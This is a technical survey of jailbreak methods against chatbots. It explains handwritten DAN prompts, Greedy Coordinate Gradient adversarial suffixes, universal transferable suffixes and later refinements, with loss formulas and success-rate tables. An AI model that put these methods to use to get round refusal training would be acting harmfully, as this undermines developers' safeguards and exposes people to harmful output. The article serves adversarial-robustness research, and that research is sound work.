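# Fixed-input jailbreak attacks on language models, from adversarial suffixes to AutoDAN

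## What a fixed-input jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A fixed-input jailbreak is a single block of text, completed before the model starts to answer, that anyone can paste into a chat window and send. Users wrote the first of these by hand in late 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out. Since 2023 researchers have also generated them with programs that try thousands of candidate texts and keep whichever makes the model most likely to comply. They want to learn what a real attacker could achieve and how a safety-trained model behaves in the worst case, which testing with ordinary questions is unlikely to reveal.

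### Tokens, templates and refusals

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "upon" has probability 1/4 after "Once", and "a" has probability 1/2 after "Once upon", then "upon a" has probability 1/8 after "Once".

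Each new token depends on everything before it, including what the model has just written. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a model that begins its response with harmful output keeps producing it without further intervention. Most computed attacks exploit this by aiming only for a compliant opening, called the target string.

The user of a chatbot writes only part of what the model reads. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with an exchange in which a user greets the bot, the bot introduces itself, and the user asks for the sum of 1 and 2. The application inserts a marker before each message to show whose turn it is, and after the last message it adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This wrapping is called the chat template, and it commonly includes a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing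 instructions to the model. An attacker can write anything in the user's message but cannot change the markers, so some fixed tokens always stand between the attack text and the answer. Earlier methods had often assumed that the attacker controls the text right up to the first word of output, which makes an attack much easier.

Language models learn to refuse requests in training that comes after they have learned to predict text. A model trained only to predict text scraped from the internet will continue a dangerous passage much as it would a recipe. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with suitable answers (instruction tuning). Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose which answers they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences and adjust the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly.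 If annotators prefer a polite refusal to a dangerous answer, the opening words of a refusal become the most likely continuation of a dangerous request.

So a refusal is also a prediction, and training has made the compliant opening unlikely but not necessarily impossible. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this training as an after-the-fact "repair" of models that could already generate harmful content. A jailbreak is a context that makes the compliant opening likely again.

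### One text, one answer

A jailbreak input is fixed if nothing in it depends on the model's reply. Finding it may still take an enormous search. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), Zou and colleagues' method for swapping tokens with the help of gradients, tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens. The attacker then sends the string in one message and gets one answer.

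Surveys do not always classify these attacks by whether the message is fixed. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, sorted 43 jailbreak methods by how the attacker interacts with a model and put GCG under "iterative", which describes its search rather than the message it produces. The difference matters a lot to a chatbot's operator, because if the search runs on the attacker's own copy of another model, the operator sees no sign of it until the finished text arrives.

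The definition excludes multi-turn persuasion, in which the attacker builds each message on the model's last reply. It also excludes prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in a document that the model processes for an innocent user, and fine-tuning, which alters the model and can leave the request unchanged. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that opens harmlessly and escalates by referring back to the model's own answers. The paper also cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data are benign. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the inference stage, when the model is in use. Fixed-input attacks belong to the inference stage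 and do not change the model's weights.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which estimate how changing the token at each position in the attack text would raise or lower the probability of the target string. Grey-box access, which some commercial interfaces have offered, provides the probabilities of output tokens but not the weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the text of the answers.

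These levels describe the search, which can be run on a different model from the one being attacked. Zou and colleagues optimised their strings on Vicuna, a chatbot whose weights anyone can download, and then sent them to ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, where they had only an ordinary customer's access. Success on a model the attacker did not optimise against is called transfer.

Access is also related to what the text looks like. Across their 43 methods, Zhou and colleagues found that white-box attacks that target the opening of the answer tend to use nonsensical prompts (a correlation of 0.57) and tend not to target closed commercial models (−0.53). Both correlations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But many of the methods copy earlier ones, as Zhou and colleagues warn, and a cluster of GCG's descendants will produce such a correlation whether or not using gradients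 requires gibberish. At least one of the methods described below uses gradients and produces readable English.

### Perplexity

"Nonsensical" has a standard measure. The perplexity of a text is the exponential of its average surprise per token, where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

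If a model gives the four tokens "Once upon a time" illustrative probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, the whole phrase has probability 1/256. Its perplexity is the fourth root of the inverse, which is 4, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Replacing "time" with "gasket", at a probability of 1/20,000, lowers the phrase's probability to 1/2,560,000 and raises its perplexity to 40. That tenfold increase comes from one unlikely token out of four, and a computed string can consist almost entirely of such tokens.

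The score depends on which model computes it. Because the score is an average, a few strange tokens in a long readable passage barely change it.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the perplexity of attack texts with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. A handwritten jailbreak prompt scored about 23. GCG's texts averaged about 1,532 when the search was run against Vicuna and about 459 against Guanaco, another open chatbot. A filter that rejects high-perplexity messages can use this difference to block GCG's texts, so several groups looked for attack texts that read like ordinary prose.

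### Kinds of attack text

Token-level strings are the computed gibberish just described. The attacker leaves the request intact and adds an adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens optimised to make the model comply. Some suffixes contain fragments of English, and Zou and colleagues found one that roughly amounted to an instruction to repeat the first sentence, but they mostly read like unrelated scraps of text.

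Readable prompts work through their meaning. They may assign the model a role, set a scene or lay down rules for the answer. They also tend to be long. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared online and found that they averaged 555 tokens, compared with 20 for GCG.

Two separate methods for automatically generating readable text are called AutoDAN, and they are easily confused in the literature. AutoDAN (Liu) starts from a handwritten prompt and evolves it with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and rewrites a population of prompts and keeps those that score best. The result is a long prompt, rather than a short suffix, that the attacker combines with the question. AutoDAN (Zhu), introduced by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues in *AutoDAN* (2023), writes a suffix one token at a time from left to right, using gradients and a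 preference for fluent text. Peng and colleagues add to the confusion in their review by listing AutoDAN (Liu) under "gradient-based token optimization", although its genetic search scores prompts by the probability of the target string and needs no gradients.

Zhu and colleagues compare the attacks by readability and length. GCG's strings are unreadable. An earlier gradient method by Jones and colleagues produces readable text, but of no more than three tokens, which is too short to jailbreak a model. Handwritten prompts are both long and readable, and AutoDAN (Zhu) was an attempt to produce such prompts with gradients.

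Repeated random variation doesn't need a carefully built text. The attacker takes a request, randomly changes its capitalization, spelling or word order, and sends one altered copy after another until the model answers one. Each copy is a fixed input, but the attack is a long series of them, so its success rate means little unless you know how many copies the attacker sent.

### From DAN to GCG

Handwritten jailbreaks of this kind begin with "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which a Reddit user posted in 2022. In a DAN prompt, the user asks the model to play a character that has no restrictions and will answer anything. Variants spread quickly. The 1,405 prompts collected by Shen and colleagues date from December 2022 to December 2023, and 803 user accounts shared them. Most accounts contributed once, but 28 continued for more than 100 days and shared nine prompts each on average, which looks much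 like optimisation by hand.

Shen and colleagues report five such prompts that succeeded 95 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the earliest of which had been online for over 240 days. Those five were the best of a very large collection, and the test questions included political lobbying and legal opinions, where success rates were highest and a compliant answer is hardly alarming. Liu and colleagues tried one handwritten DAN prompt on a different set of harmful requests and got 34 per cent on Vicuna and 2 per cent on the chat version of Llama 2. Some prompts evidently worked very well, but nobody could count on the next one working, or on an old one still working after an update. When OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71 per cent of the collected prompts fell below a 10 per cent success rate. Even then, changing a tenth of the words in the most effective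 prompts raised their success rate from 48 per cent back up to 86.

Research on automatic attacks is older and began with a different problem, fooling text classifiers. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) represents each token as a one-hot vector and takes the gradient with respect to that vector to estimate the effect of every possible token swap at once. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes only small changes, while swapping a token is a discrete jump. *AutoPrompt* (Shin et al., 2020) uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate swaps, then runs the model on them to see which one actually helps.

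These techniques did badly against chatbots at first. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA, two of the strongest text attacks of the time, by using them to choose 30 tokens to insert into a conversation to make a model produce toxic words. ARCA succeeded in up to 84 per cent of cases on GPT-2, which has had no safety training, but in at most 8 per cent on Vicuna, where GBDA succeeded in about 1 per cent.

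That could mean that safety training works, or only that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on GPT-2, using puzzles whose solutions they already had. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but if the phrase "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the likely next token is a closing bracket. An attack that has to produce that bracket therefore has at least one solution, which a brute-force search has already found. ARCA solved 11 per cent of these puzzles, and 31 per cent when allowed ten times as many tokens. GBDA stayed below 10 per cent throughout. An attack that misses known solutions on an easy model is a poor test of whether a harder one is safe, so the low numbers on Vicuna were not evidence of robustness.

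In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues attacked chatbots that also accept images, and succeeded every time on all four models tested. An optimiser can follow the gradient in small steps through pixel values, which vary continuously, but not through tokens, which are discrete. They conjectured that a better search over text would break text-only models too.

Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published GCG in July 2023. It modifies AutoPrompt slightly by considering swaps at every position of the suffix at each step, instead of at one position picked in advance. GCG made Vicuna reproduce 88 per cent of a set of harmful strings word for word, compared with 25 per cent for AutoPrompt. The two AutoDAN papers followed in October. Liu and colleagues used the handwritten DAN prompts in their search. Zhu and colleagues gave their search no examples, but report that it still produced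 strategies familiar from the handwritten prompts.

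## Replacing tokens with the help of gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient starts with a request, a target string and a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks. It replaces one suffix token at a time, over hundreds of steps, to make the model more likely to begin its answer with the target. Zou and colleagues built the method from parts of earlier work and credit its success to how they combined them. An attacker needs white-box access to run it.

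### The token-forcing loss

The search needs a score that can improve gradually. Whether the model complied is no use at first, because nearly every early suffix fails and one failure looks much like another. The probability of the target string is more informative, since it moves a little with almost every swap. Let $x_{1:n}$ stand for everything the model reads before it answers (the chat template, the request and the suffix), and let $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ stand for the $H$ tokens of the target. The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

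$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

The attacker wants a lower loss but may change only the suffix tokens. A program can compute the loss in one run of the model, without generating an answer, by placing the target after the input and reading the probability of each target token given everything before it.

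Suppose a chatbot has been trained to refuse riddles, and an attacker asks for one with the target "Here's a riddle", which is three tokens long in this example. With the current suffix, the model gives "Here's" a probability of 0.2, "a" a probability of 0.5 after "Here's", and "riddle" a probability of 0.8 after that. The target's probability is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the loss is −ln 0.08 = 2.53. The first token accounts for 1.61 of this loss because the model could open with a refusal instead. A good token swap in the suffix then raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, which raises the target's probability to 0.378 and lowers the loss to 0.97.

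Suppose the chatbot always writes the most likely next token. Before the swap, "Here's" had a probability of 0.2 and could easily have been less likely than the first word of a refusal. After the swap, every target token has a probability above one half, so each is the most likely token at its position and the chatbot writes the whole target. It could still refuse right after that, because the loss covers only the target.

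An attacker could guard against this by using an entire answer as the target. Zou and colleagues decided not to, because an entire answer is only one of many acceptable wordings, and the model may assign others a higher probability. An entire answer also fits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work on many.

A target of only "Sure" constrains the answer too little. Zou and colleagues note that earlier attacks through images often needed to fix only the first token of the answer. A text suffix, though, can make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. If the suffix amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke", the chatbot might well answer "Sure" and tell a joke, so the loss would be low but the attacker would not get the riddle. Zou and colleagues therefore use a target that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a riddle about clocks". A suffix that makes the model drop the request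 also makes that opening unlikely, so its loss is high.

### One step of the search

The method is greedy because each step takes the best available swap without looking ahead. Each step changes only one coordinate, which is one position in the suffix. The gradient narrows down which swaps to try.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of, say, 32,000 tokens, testing every possible single-token swap would take about 640,000 runs of the model.

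The first layer of a language model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Software normally looks up the embedding by the token's number, and a lookup has no gradient. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*, multiplying a one-hot vector (a 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else) by the matrix of all embeddings gives the same result, and a multiplication does have a gradient. A single backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input, then scores every vocabulary entry at every position of the suffix. *TAO-Attack* (2026) expresses the score of token $v$ at position $i$ as

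$$g_{v,i} = \mathbf{e}_v^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the embedding of $v$ and $\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding now at position $i$. The more negative the score, the more the loss should fall if $v$ went there.

GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative scores at each of the 20 positions, which makes a shortlist of 5,120 swaps. It then builds 512 candidates, each a copy of the current suffix with one token changed, by picking a random position and then a random token from the 256 kept there. Each swap on the shortlist has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being tried. GCG runs the model on all 512 candidates, computes their exact losses, and makes the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix. Then it computes a new gradient and repeats the process.

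The published algorithm always replaces the current suffix with the best of the 512 candidates, even if all of them are worse and the loss goes up. This may help the search escape a local minimum, but it also means that the last suffix of a run may not be the best one it found.

Another difficulty is that the search works with tokens, but the attacker has to send text. The tokens "to" and "day" together make the text "today", which the model's tokenizer may well turn into a single token, in which case the model receives a different input from the one the search tested. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes how GCG handles this. It converts each candidate to text, splits the text into tokens again and drops the candidate if the tokens have changed, unless that would leave no candidates.

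A full 500-step run tests 256,000 candidates, which takes a lot of computing for one attack but covers only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens that a vocabulary of 32,000 allows. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) put a search on two models at once at 513,000 model evaluations, which matches 500 steps with one gradient computation and 512 candidates per model at each step. They estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image models, where one to five gradient computations can be enough.

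### Why GCG has to check the gradient's estimates

The estimate that GCG inherits from HotFlip is rough because it assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one token's embedding to another's. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which applies HotFlip to training text instead of chatbot messages, gives the formula for replacing token $r$ with token $w$:

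$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (\mathbf{e}_w - \mathbf{e}_r)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_r}\mathcal{L}$$

The embedding of the current token, $\mathbf{e}_r$, is the same for every candidate at a given position, so GCG can leave it out when ranking those candidates, which gives the simpler score above.

A made-up example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose the gradient at the current token is (−1, 0), so the loss falls as the first coordinate increases. Replacement A would move the embedding by (1, 0), for an estimated change of −1. Replacement B would move it by (2, 5), for an estimated change of −2, so it ranks higher. But suppose the true change is the estimate plus a tenth of the squared length of the move. Then A changes the loss by −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, while B raises it by −2 + 2.9 = 0.9.

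*TAO-Attack* criticises GCG for ranking moves by a dot product. The dot product depends on a move's length as well as its direction, so a long move that goes mostly sideways can outrank a short one that goes straight downhill.

Cardoso and colleagues measured how reliable the estimate is in practice. They used it as GCG does, but to find prompts that strongly activate particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, rather than to find jailbreaks. They replayed earlier runs, generated new candidates from the 1,024 top-ranked tokens and recorded which ones improved the prompt. The improvements were spread almost evenly across these ranks, so a token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, they found more improvements among the better-ranked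 ones.

So the gradient seems good enough to separate promising tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, but poor at ranking them. If this holds for jailbreaks too, it makes sense to draw a random batch from a long list of top-ranked tokens, as GCG does, instead of testing only the few at the top. The gradient can also miss good replacements entirely. Cardoso and colleagues tried tokens to which the model assigned high probability in context, and found many improvements that the gradient had ranked badly. The worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting.

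The attack picks the winning candidate by its exact loss, so an inaccurate gradient mainly wastes tests on poor candidates. An approximation that takes less compute can therefore replace the exact gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass with a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the model's hidden states.

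### The change from AutoPrompt

The combination of a gradient shortlist and exact checks comes from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020). The researchers wanted to find out what language models had already learned about tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They added a few "trigger" tokens to every review and searched for ones that made the model fill in a blank with the right label. On RoBERTa, a model from 2019, the triggers gave an accuracy of 91 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a prompt the researchers wrote themselves. The best trigger was a string of unrelated words.

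GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in spreading each batch of candidate replacements over all the positions, which Zou and colleagues call a "seemingly minor change". With the same batch size, this requires no extra runs of the model.

Testing swaps across all positions in each step, as GCG does, helps if useful swaps are unevenly distributed. Suppose that only two of the 20 positions currently offer a swap that would lower the loss. AutoPrompt, if it picks one position at random, chooses one of those two in only one step out of ten on average, while GCG tests about 51 candidates at those two positions in every step. AutoPrompt searches its chosen position much more thoroughly, but many of its tests are redundant. Zou and colleagues gave both methods batches of 512 and shortlists of 256 tokens per position. A single position then offers at most 256 different swaps, so at least half of AutoPrompt's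 tests in a step must be repeats, if the baseline used those settings as stated.

### One suffix for many requests

The search described so far produces a suffix for a single request. Zou and colleagues also wanted a universal suffix, which an attacker could add to almost any request without running the search again.

To find a universal suffix, GCG optimises a single suffix against all the training requests, each with its own target that repeats the request. It adds together the gradients for each request before making the shortlist, then scores each candidate by the sum of its losses over the requests. Suppose one swap lowers the loss on a riddle request by 1.0 but raises the loss on a limerick request by 0.8, while another swap lowers both by 0.3. A search on the riddle alone would take the first swap. The summed changes are −0.2 and −0.6, so the universal search takes the second.

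Before adding the gradients, Zou and colleagues clip each one to a length of 1 so that a request with an unusually steep gradient can't fill the shortlist on its own. They start the search with one request and add the next only when the suffix works on all the requests so far. They found that this gave better results than using every request from the start, though one difficult request can delay all the later ones.

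The computation per step grows with the number of requests, because GCG has to score every candidate on each of them. With 25 requests, a batch of 512 candidates takes 12,800 evaluations per step, compared with 512 for a single request.

The same sums can run over several models. If the models share a tokenizer, their gradients can be added directly, because each gradient has one entry for each token of the same vocabulary. Zou and colleagues combined two sizes of Vicuna this way, and in one run added two sizes of Guanaco, to make the suffixes they later tried on commercial chatbots.

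### Two methods that optimise continuous values

The search is laborious because tokens are discrete. Zou and colleagues report that jailbreaking a model is fairly trivial if the attacker can adjust the embeddings directly. But a chat window accepts only text, and an optimised embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token. PEZ and GBDA, two of the methods that Zou and colleagues compared with GCG, search with continuous optimisation but still produce real tokens.

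*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which keeps a continuous vector for each position of the prompt. At every step, PEZ finds the real token embedding nearest to each vector and computes the gradient there, but applies the update to the continuous vector. Small updates can therefore build up until a vector is closer to a different token. At the end, PEZ replaces each vector with its nearest token. Wen and colleagues used the method, among other things, to find short prompts that make an image generator imitate a given picture.

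*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which gives every position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and optimises these distributions. During the search, the model's input at each position is a weighted average of token embeddings, which can change smoothly. The weights come from the Gumbel-softmax, a formula that adds random noise and has a temperature setting. As the temperature approaches zero, the weight at each position concentrates on a single token. After the search, the attacker samples texts from the distributions and tests them until one works.

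Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to fool text classifiers, and in almost all their tests it cut the accuracy of three models to below 10 per cent. Making a classifier mislabel gibberish proves very little, so the altered text has to keep its original meaning, and the GBDA loss includes penalties for unnatural wording and for straying from the original. Zou and colleagues suspect that this focus on preserving meaning is part of the reason nobody had found suffixes like theirs before. A jailbreak suffix can be gibberish, because a chatbot has clearly failed if the suffix makes it comply with a forbidden request.

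Carlini and colleagues, who had tested GBDA on chatbots a month earlier, also stressed that such methods mostly succeed at the tasks they were designed for. It is much harder to make a model write a particular text some distance after the attack tokens.

### White-box results on Vicuna and Llama 2

Zou and colleagues ran GCG, AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open chatbots from 2023 that newer models have superseded. They took the test items from AdvBench, their own set of harmful strings and requests.

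In the first test, the model had to reproduce each of 100 strings exactly. The strings averaged 16 tokens, and the user's message consisted only of the 20 attack tokens. In the second, each of 100 requests got its own suffix, and an attack succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which a person sometimes had to judge. For the third, Zou and colleagues optimised one universal suffix on 25 requests, then also tried it on 100 requests not used in the search. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

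| Model | Method | Exact string | Single behaviour | Universal, 25 training requests | Universal, 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
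| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

The exact-string test is the best comparison of the search methods. An attack succeeds only if the model produces the target string exactly, so nobody has to judge the answer, and a compliant opening followed by a refusal cannot count. GCG succeeds far more often than AutoPrompt on this test. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate is 57 per cent (Zou and colleagues once give it as 55 in their text), while AutoPrompt almost never succeeds. The average final loss on Vicuna was 0.1 for GCG, 0.5 for AutoPrompt, 2.3 for PEZ and 2.9 for GBDA.

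On Vicuna's behaviours, the change from AutoPrompt made almost no difference, because AutoPrompt, published in 2020, already succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time. On Llama 2, the 11-point gap in the single-behaviour result could be chance. With 100 requests, it is only about one and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as independent.

The universal results on Llama 2 are much further apart. GCG's suffix worked on 22 of the 25 training requests and AutoPrompt's on 9. Each had a similar success rate on 100 requests it had not been optimised for, which shows that GCG's suffix did not depend on the wording of its training requests. But each figure describes one suffix, so the table doesn't show how often a new run would find another as good.

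GCG succeeded more often on Llama 2 with one suffix for all requests (84 per cent on new requests) than with a suffix optimised for each request (56 per cent). This is surprising, since a tailored suffix should have the advantage. Summing the loss over requests may make the search less noisy. A swap that lowers the loss on one request through an accident of wording is unlikely to do so on 25, so the swaps that survive are more likely to encourage compliance in general. The universal search also uses many more evaluations in the same number of steps, and either difference could explain the gap.

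The comparison with PEZ and GBDA is less even than the comparison with AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues ran every method for 500 steps. PEZ and GBDA optimized 16 sequences at once, with the best chosen at the end, so each used 8,000 gradient computations per attack, while GCG used 500 gradient computations and 256,000 exact evaluations. A backward pass takes more compute than a forward pass, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. PEZ and GBDA failed at these settings, but how they would have done with as much compute as GCG is unknown.

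### How the figures have held up

Later groups have found GCG less effective than the original results suggest. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates of 88, 68, 43, 33 and 23.7 per cent for GCG on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench requests. Part of that spread arises because the figures measure different things. The 88 per cent is Zou and colleagues' figure for a universal suffix tested on the requests used to train it, and they report 56 per cent for suffixes optimised separately for each request. *Sockpuppetting* attributes the wide range that remains to the randomness of the search.

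Cardoso and colleagues provide some support for this. When they repeatedly started GCG from the same prompt in their feature experiments, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. A fluent starting prompt beat a random one in 62 per cent of cases, so the arbitrary tokens GCG starts from may matter too. Small choices in the code can also affect the results. *Sockpuppetting* used a version of GCG that stops when it has found no better candidate for a while, and says this may have lowered its results.

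*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates on newer models of 62.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9 per cent for a Llama model and 4.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-4o judged the answers. The paper concludes that larger models are harder to attack. But these models come from three developers and will have had different safety training, so size may not be the reason.

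A low success rate for the standard suffix attack may understate what GCG can do, because the attack tokens don't have to come after the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) optimised them in front of it, and the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from about 45 per cent to about 60, with GPT-4 as the judge.

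## Improving gradient-guided search

Most of GCG's successors fix one weakness in its loop, which uses a gradient to propose token swaps and the exact loss to choose among them, and keep the rest. Some only change which swaps the search tests. Others change how the search moves or what it does when it stops improving. A few replace the loss, because a model can write the whole target string and still refuse.

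### Fewer wasted tests

GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the old one. The suffix changes by only one token in between, so where two successive gradients disagree, much of the disagreement may be noise. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, introduced MAC (Momentum Accelerated GCG), which draws its shortlist from a running average instead:

$$\bar{g}_t = \mu\,\bar{g}_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,g_t$$

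$g_t$ holds the current score of every token at every position, and $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier scores get. With $\mu = 0$, MAC is the same as GCG. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.6, and one token has an average score of −1.0 from earlier steps but scores +0.5 now, while another has an average of 0 and scores −0.8 now. GCG would favor the second token. MAC gives them −0.4 and −0.32, so it favors the first because of its better scores in earlier steps.

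On single requests this hardly helped. After 20 steps, the attack's success rate on Vicuna rose from 75.0 per cent to at most 76.6, and the heaviest averaging ($\mu = 0.8$) lowered it to 72.4. For one suffix shared by many requests, the average success rate rose from 38.1 to 48.6 per cent. Zhang and Wei counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and their five runs varied so much that the ten-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are independent. Their algorithm also computes the gradient for one training request at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues add the gradients of all of them. Some of the gain may therefore come from restoring the averaging over requests that the original GCG already did.

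GCG also picks positions at random, so it tests as many replacements for tokens that already help the attack as for tokens that hinder it. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, followed GCG for 1,000 steps and found that the winning swaps usually replaced tokens with positive scores. The linear estimate explains this, because a high score for the current token makes every replacement at that position look better. GCG omits that score from its ranking, even though it differs between positions.

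MAGIC, a method by Li and colleagues, replaces only tokens with positive scores. It also changes several tokens at once. If $j$ positions qualify, each candidate changes about $\sqrt{j}$ of them, so nine qualifying positions give three changes. Two swaps that help separately can hurt when combined, but computing the exact loss will reveal this.

I-GCG, from *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* by Jia, Pang and colleagues, also updates several tokens per step. It combines candidates that GCG has already tested, which requires extra loss calculations. MAGIC avoids those calculations and ran up to 1.5 times as fast as GCG. On Llama 2, MAGIC succeeded on 74 per cent of requests (80 in the MAGIC paper's introduction), compared with 54 per cent for GCG and 72 per cent for I-GCG's update rule alone. Choosing positions by gradient therefore added little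 to the success rate beyond the gain from changing several tokens.

However well a method chooses its candidates, GCG still runs the full model on every one. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, let a much smaller "draft" model, GPT-2, discard most of them first. A small model is a poor guide to what will move a large one, so Probe Sampling checks at every step how far to trust it. The draft model scores all the candidates and the large model scores a small random sample of them, the probe set. The method then compares how the two models rank that sample. If their agreement is $\alpha$, the number of candidates that go on to the large model is

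$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{B}{R}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $R$ is a constant. With 512 candidates and $R = 8$, an agreement of 0.5 sends 32 candidates on and an agreement of 0.9 sends about six. The winner is the best of these and the probe set, by the large model's loss.

The agreement score is a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Two unrelated rankings score about 0.5, so even a useless draft model would discard most of the batch. The choice of draft model still matters. With Flan-T5, the success rate on Llama 2 fell to 57 per cent, below the 69 per cent that Zhao and colleagues measured for plain GCG.

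With GPT-2 filtering the candidates, each step on Llama 2 took 2.6 seconds instead of 9.2. The success rate rose to 81 per cent, even though filtering can discard good candidates but not add any. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added randomness keeps the greedy search from settling too early.

They too counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and the rise nearly disappears under stricter judging. *TAO-Attack*, which had GPT-4 and then a person check the answers, reports success rates on Llama 2 of 54 per cent for GCG and 56 per cent for both MAC and Probe Sampling. Li and colleagues print the same three figures, but the two tables may share a source, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation. There is better evidence that Probe Sampling makes the search faster.

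### From blends of tokens to single tokens

All these methods move from one real suffix to another. PEZ and GBDA searched over continuous values instead and did badly on chatbots, partly because a blend of tokens that works well may be far from any single token. ADC, by Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), makes the blends sparser during the search, so little rounding is needed at the end.

*Claudini* (2026), a large comparison of attack methods, describes how ADC works. Like GBDA, ADC feeds the model a weighted average of token embeddings at each position. After each gradient update, it keeps only the largest weights at each position, about $2^{w}$ of them, where $w$ is a running average of the number of target tokens the model gets wrong.

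Suppose the target has ten tokens. When the model gets all of them wrong, each suffix position can blend 1,024 tokens. When three are wrong, it can blend eight, and when none are wrong, it can use only one. The search can therefore explore broadly while most of the target is wrong, and it narrows as more tokens become correct. At every step, ADC also builds a real suffix from the highest-weighted token at each position, tests it, and keeps the best one found so far.

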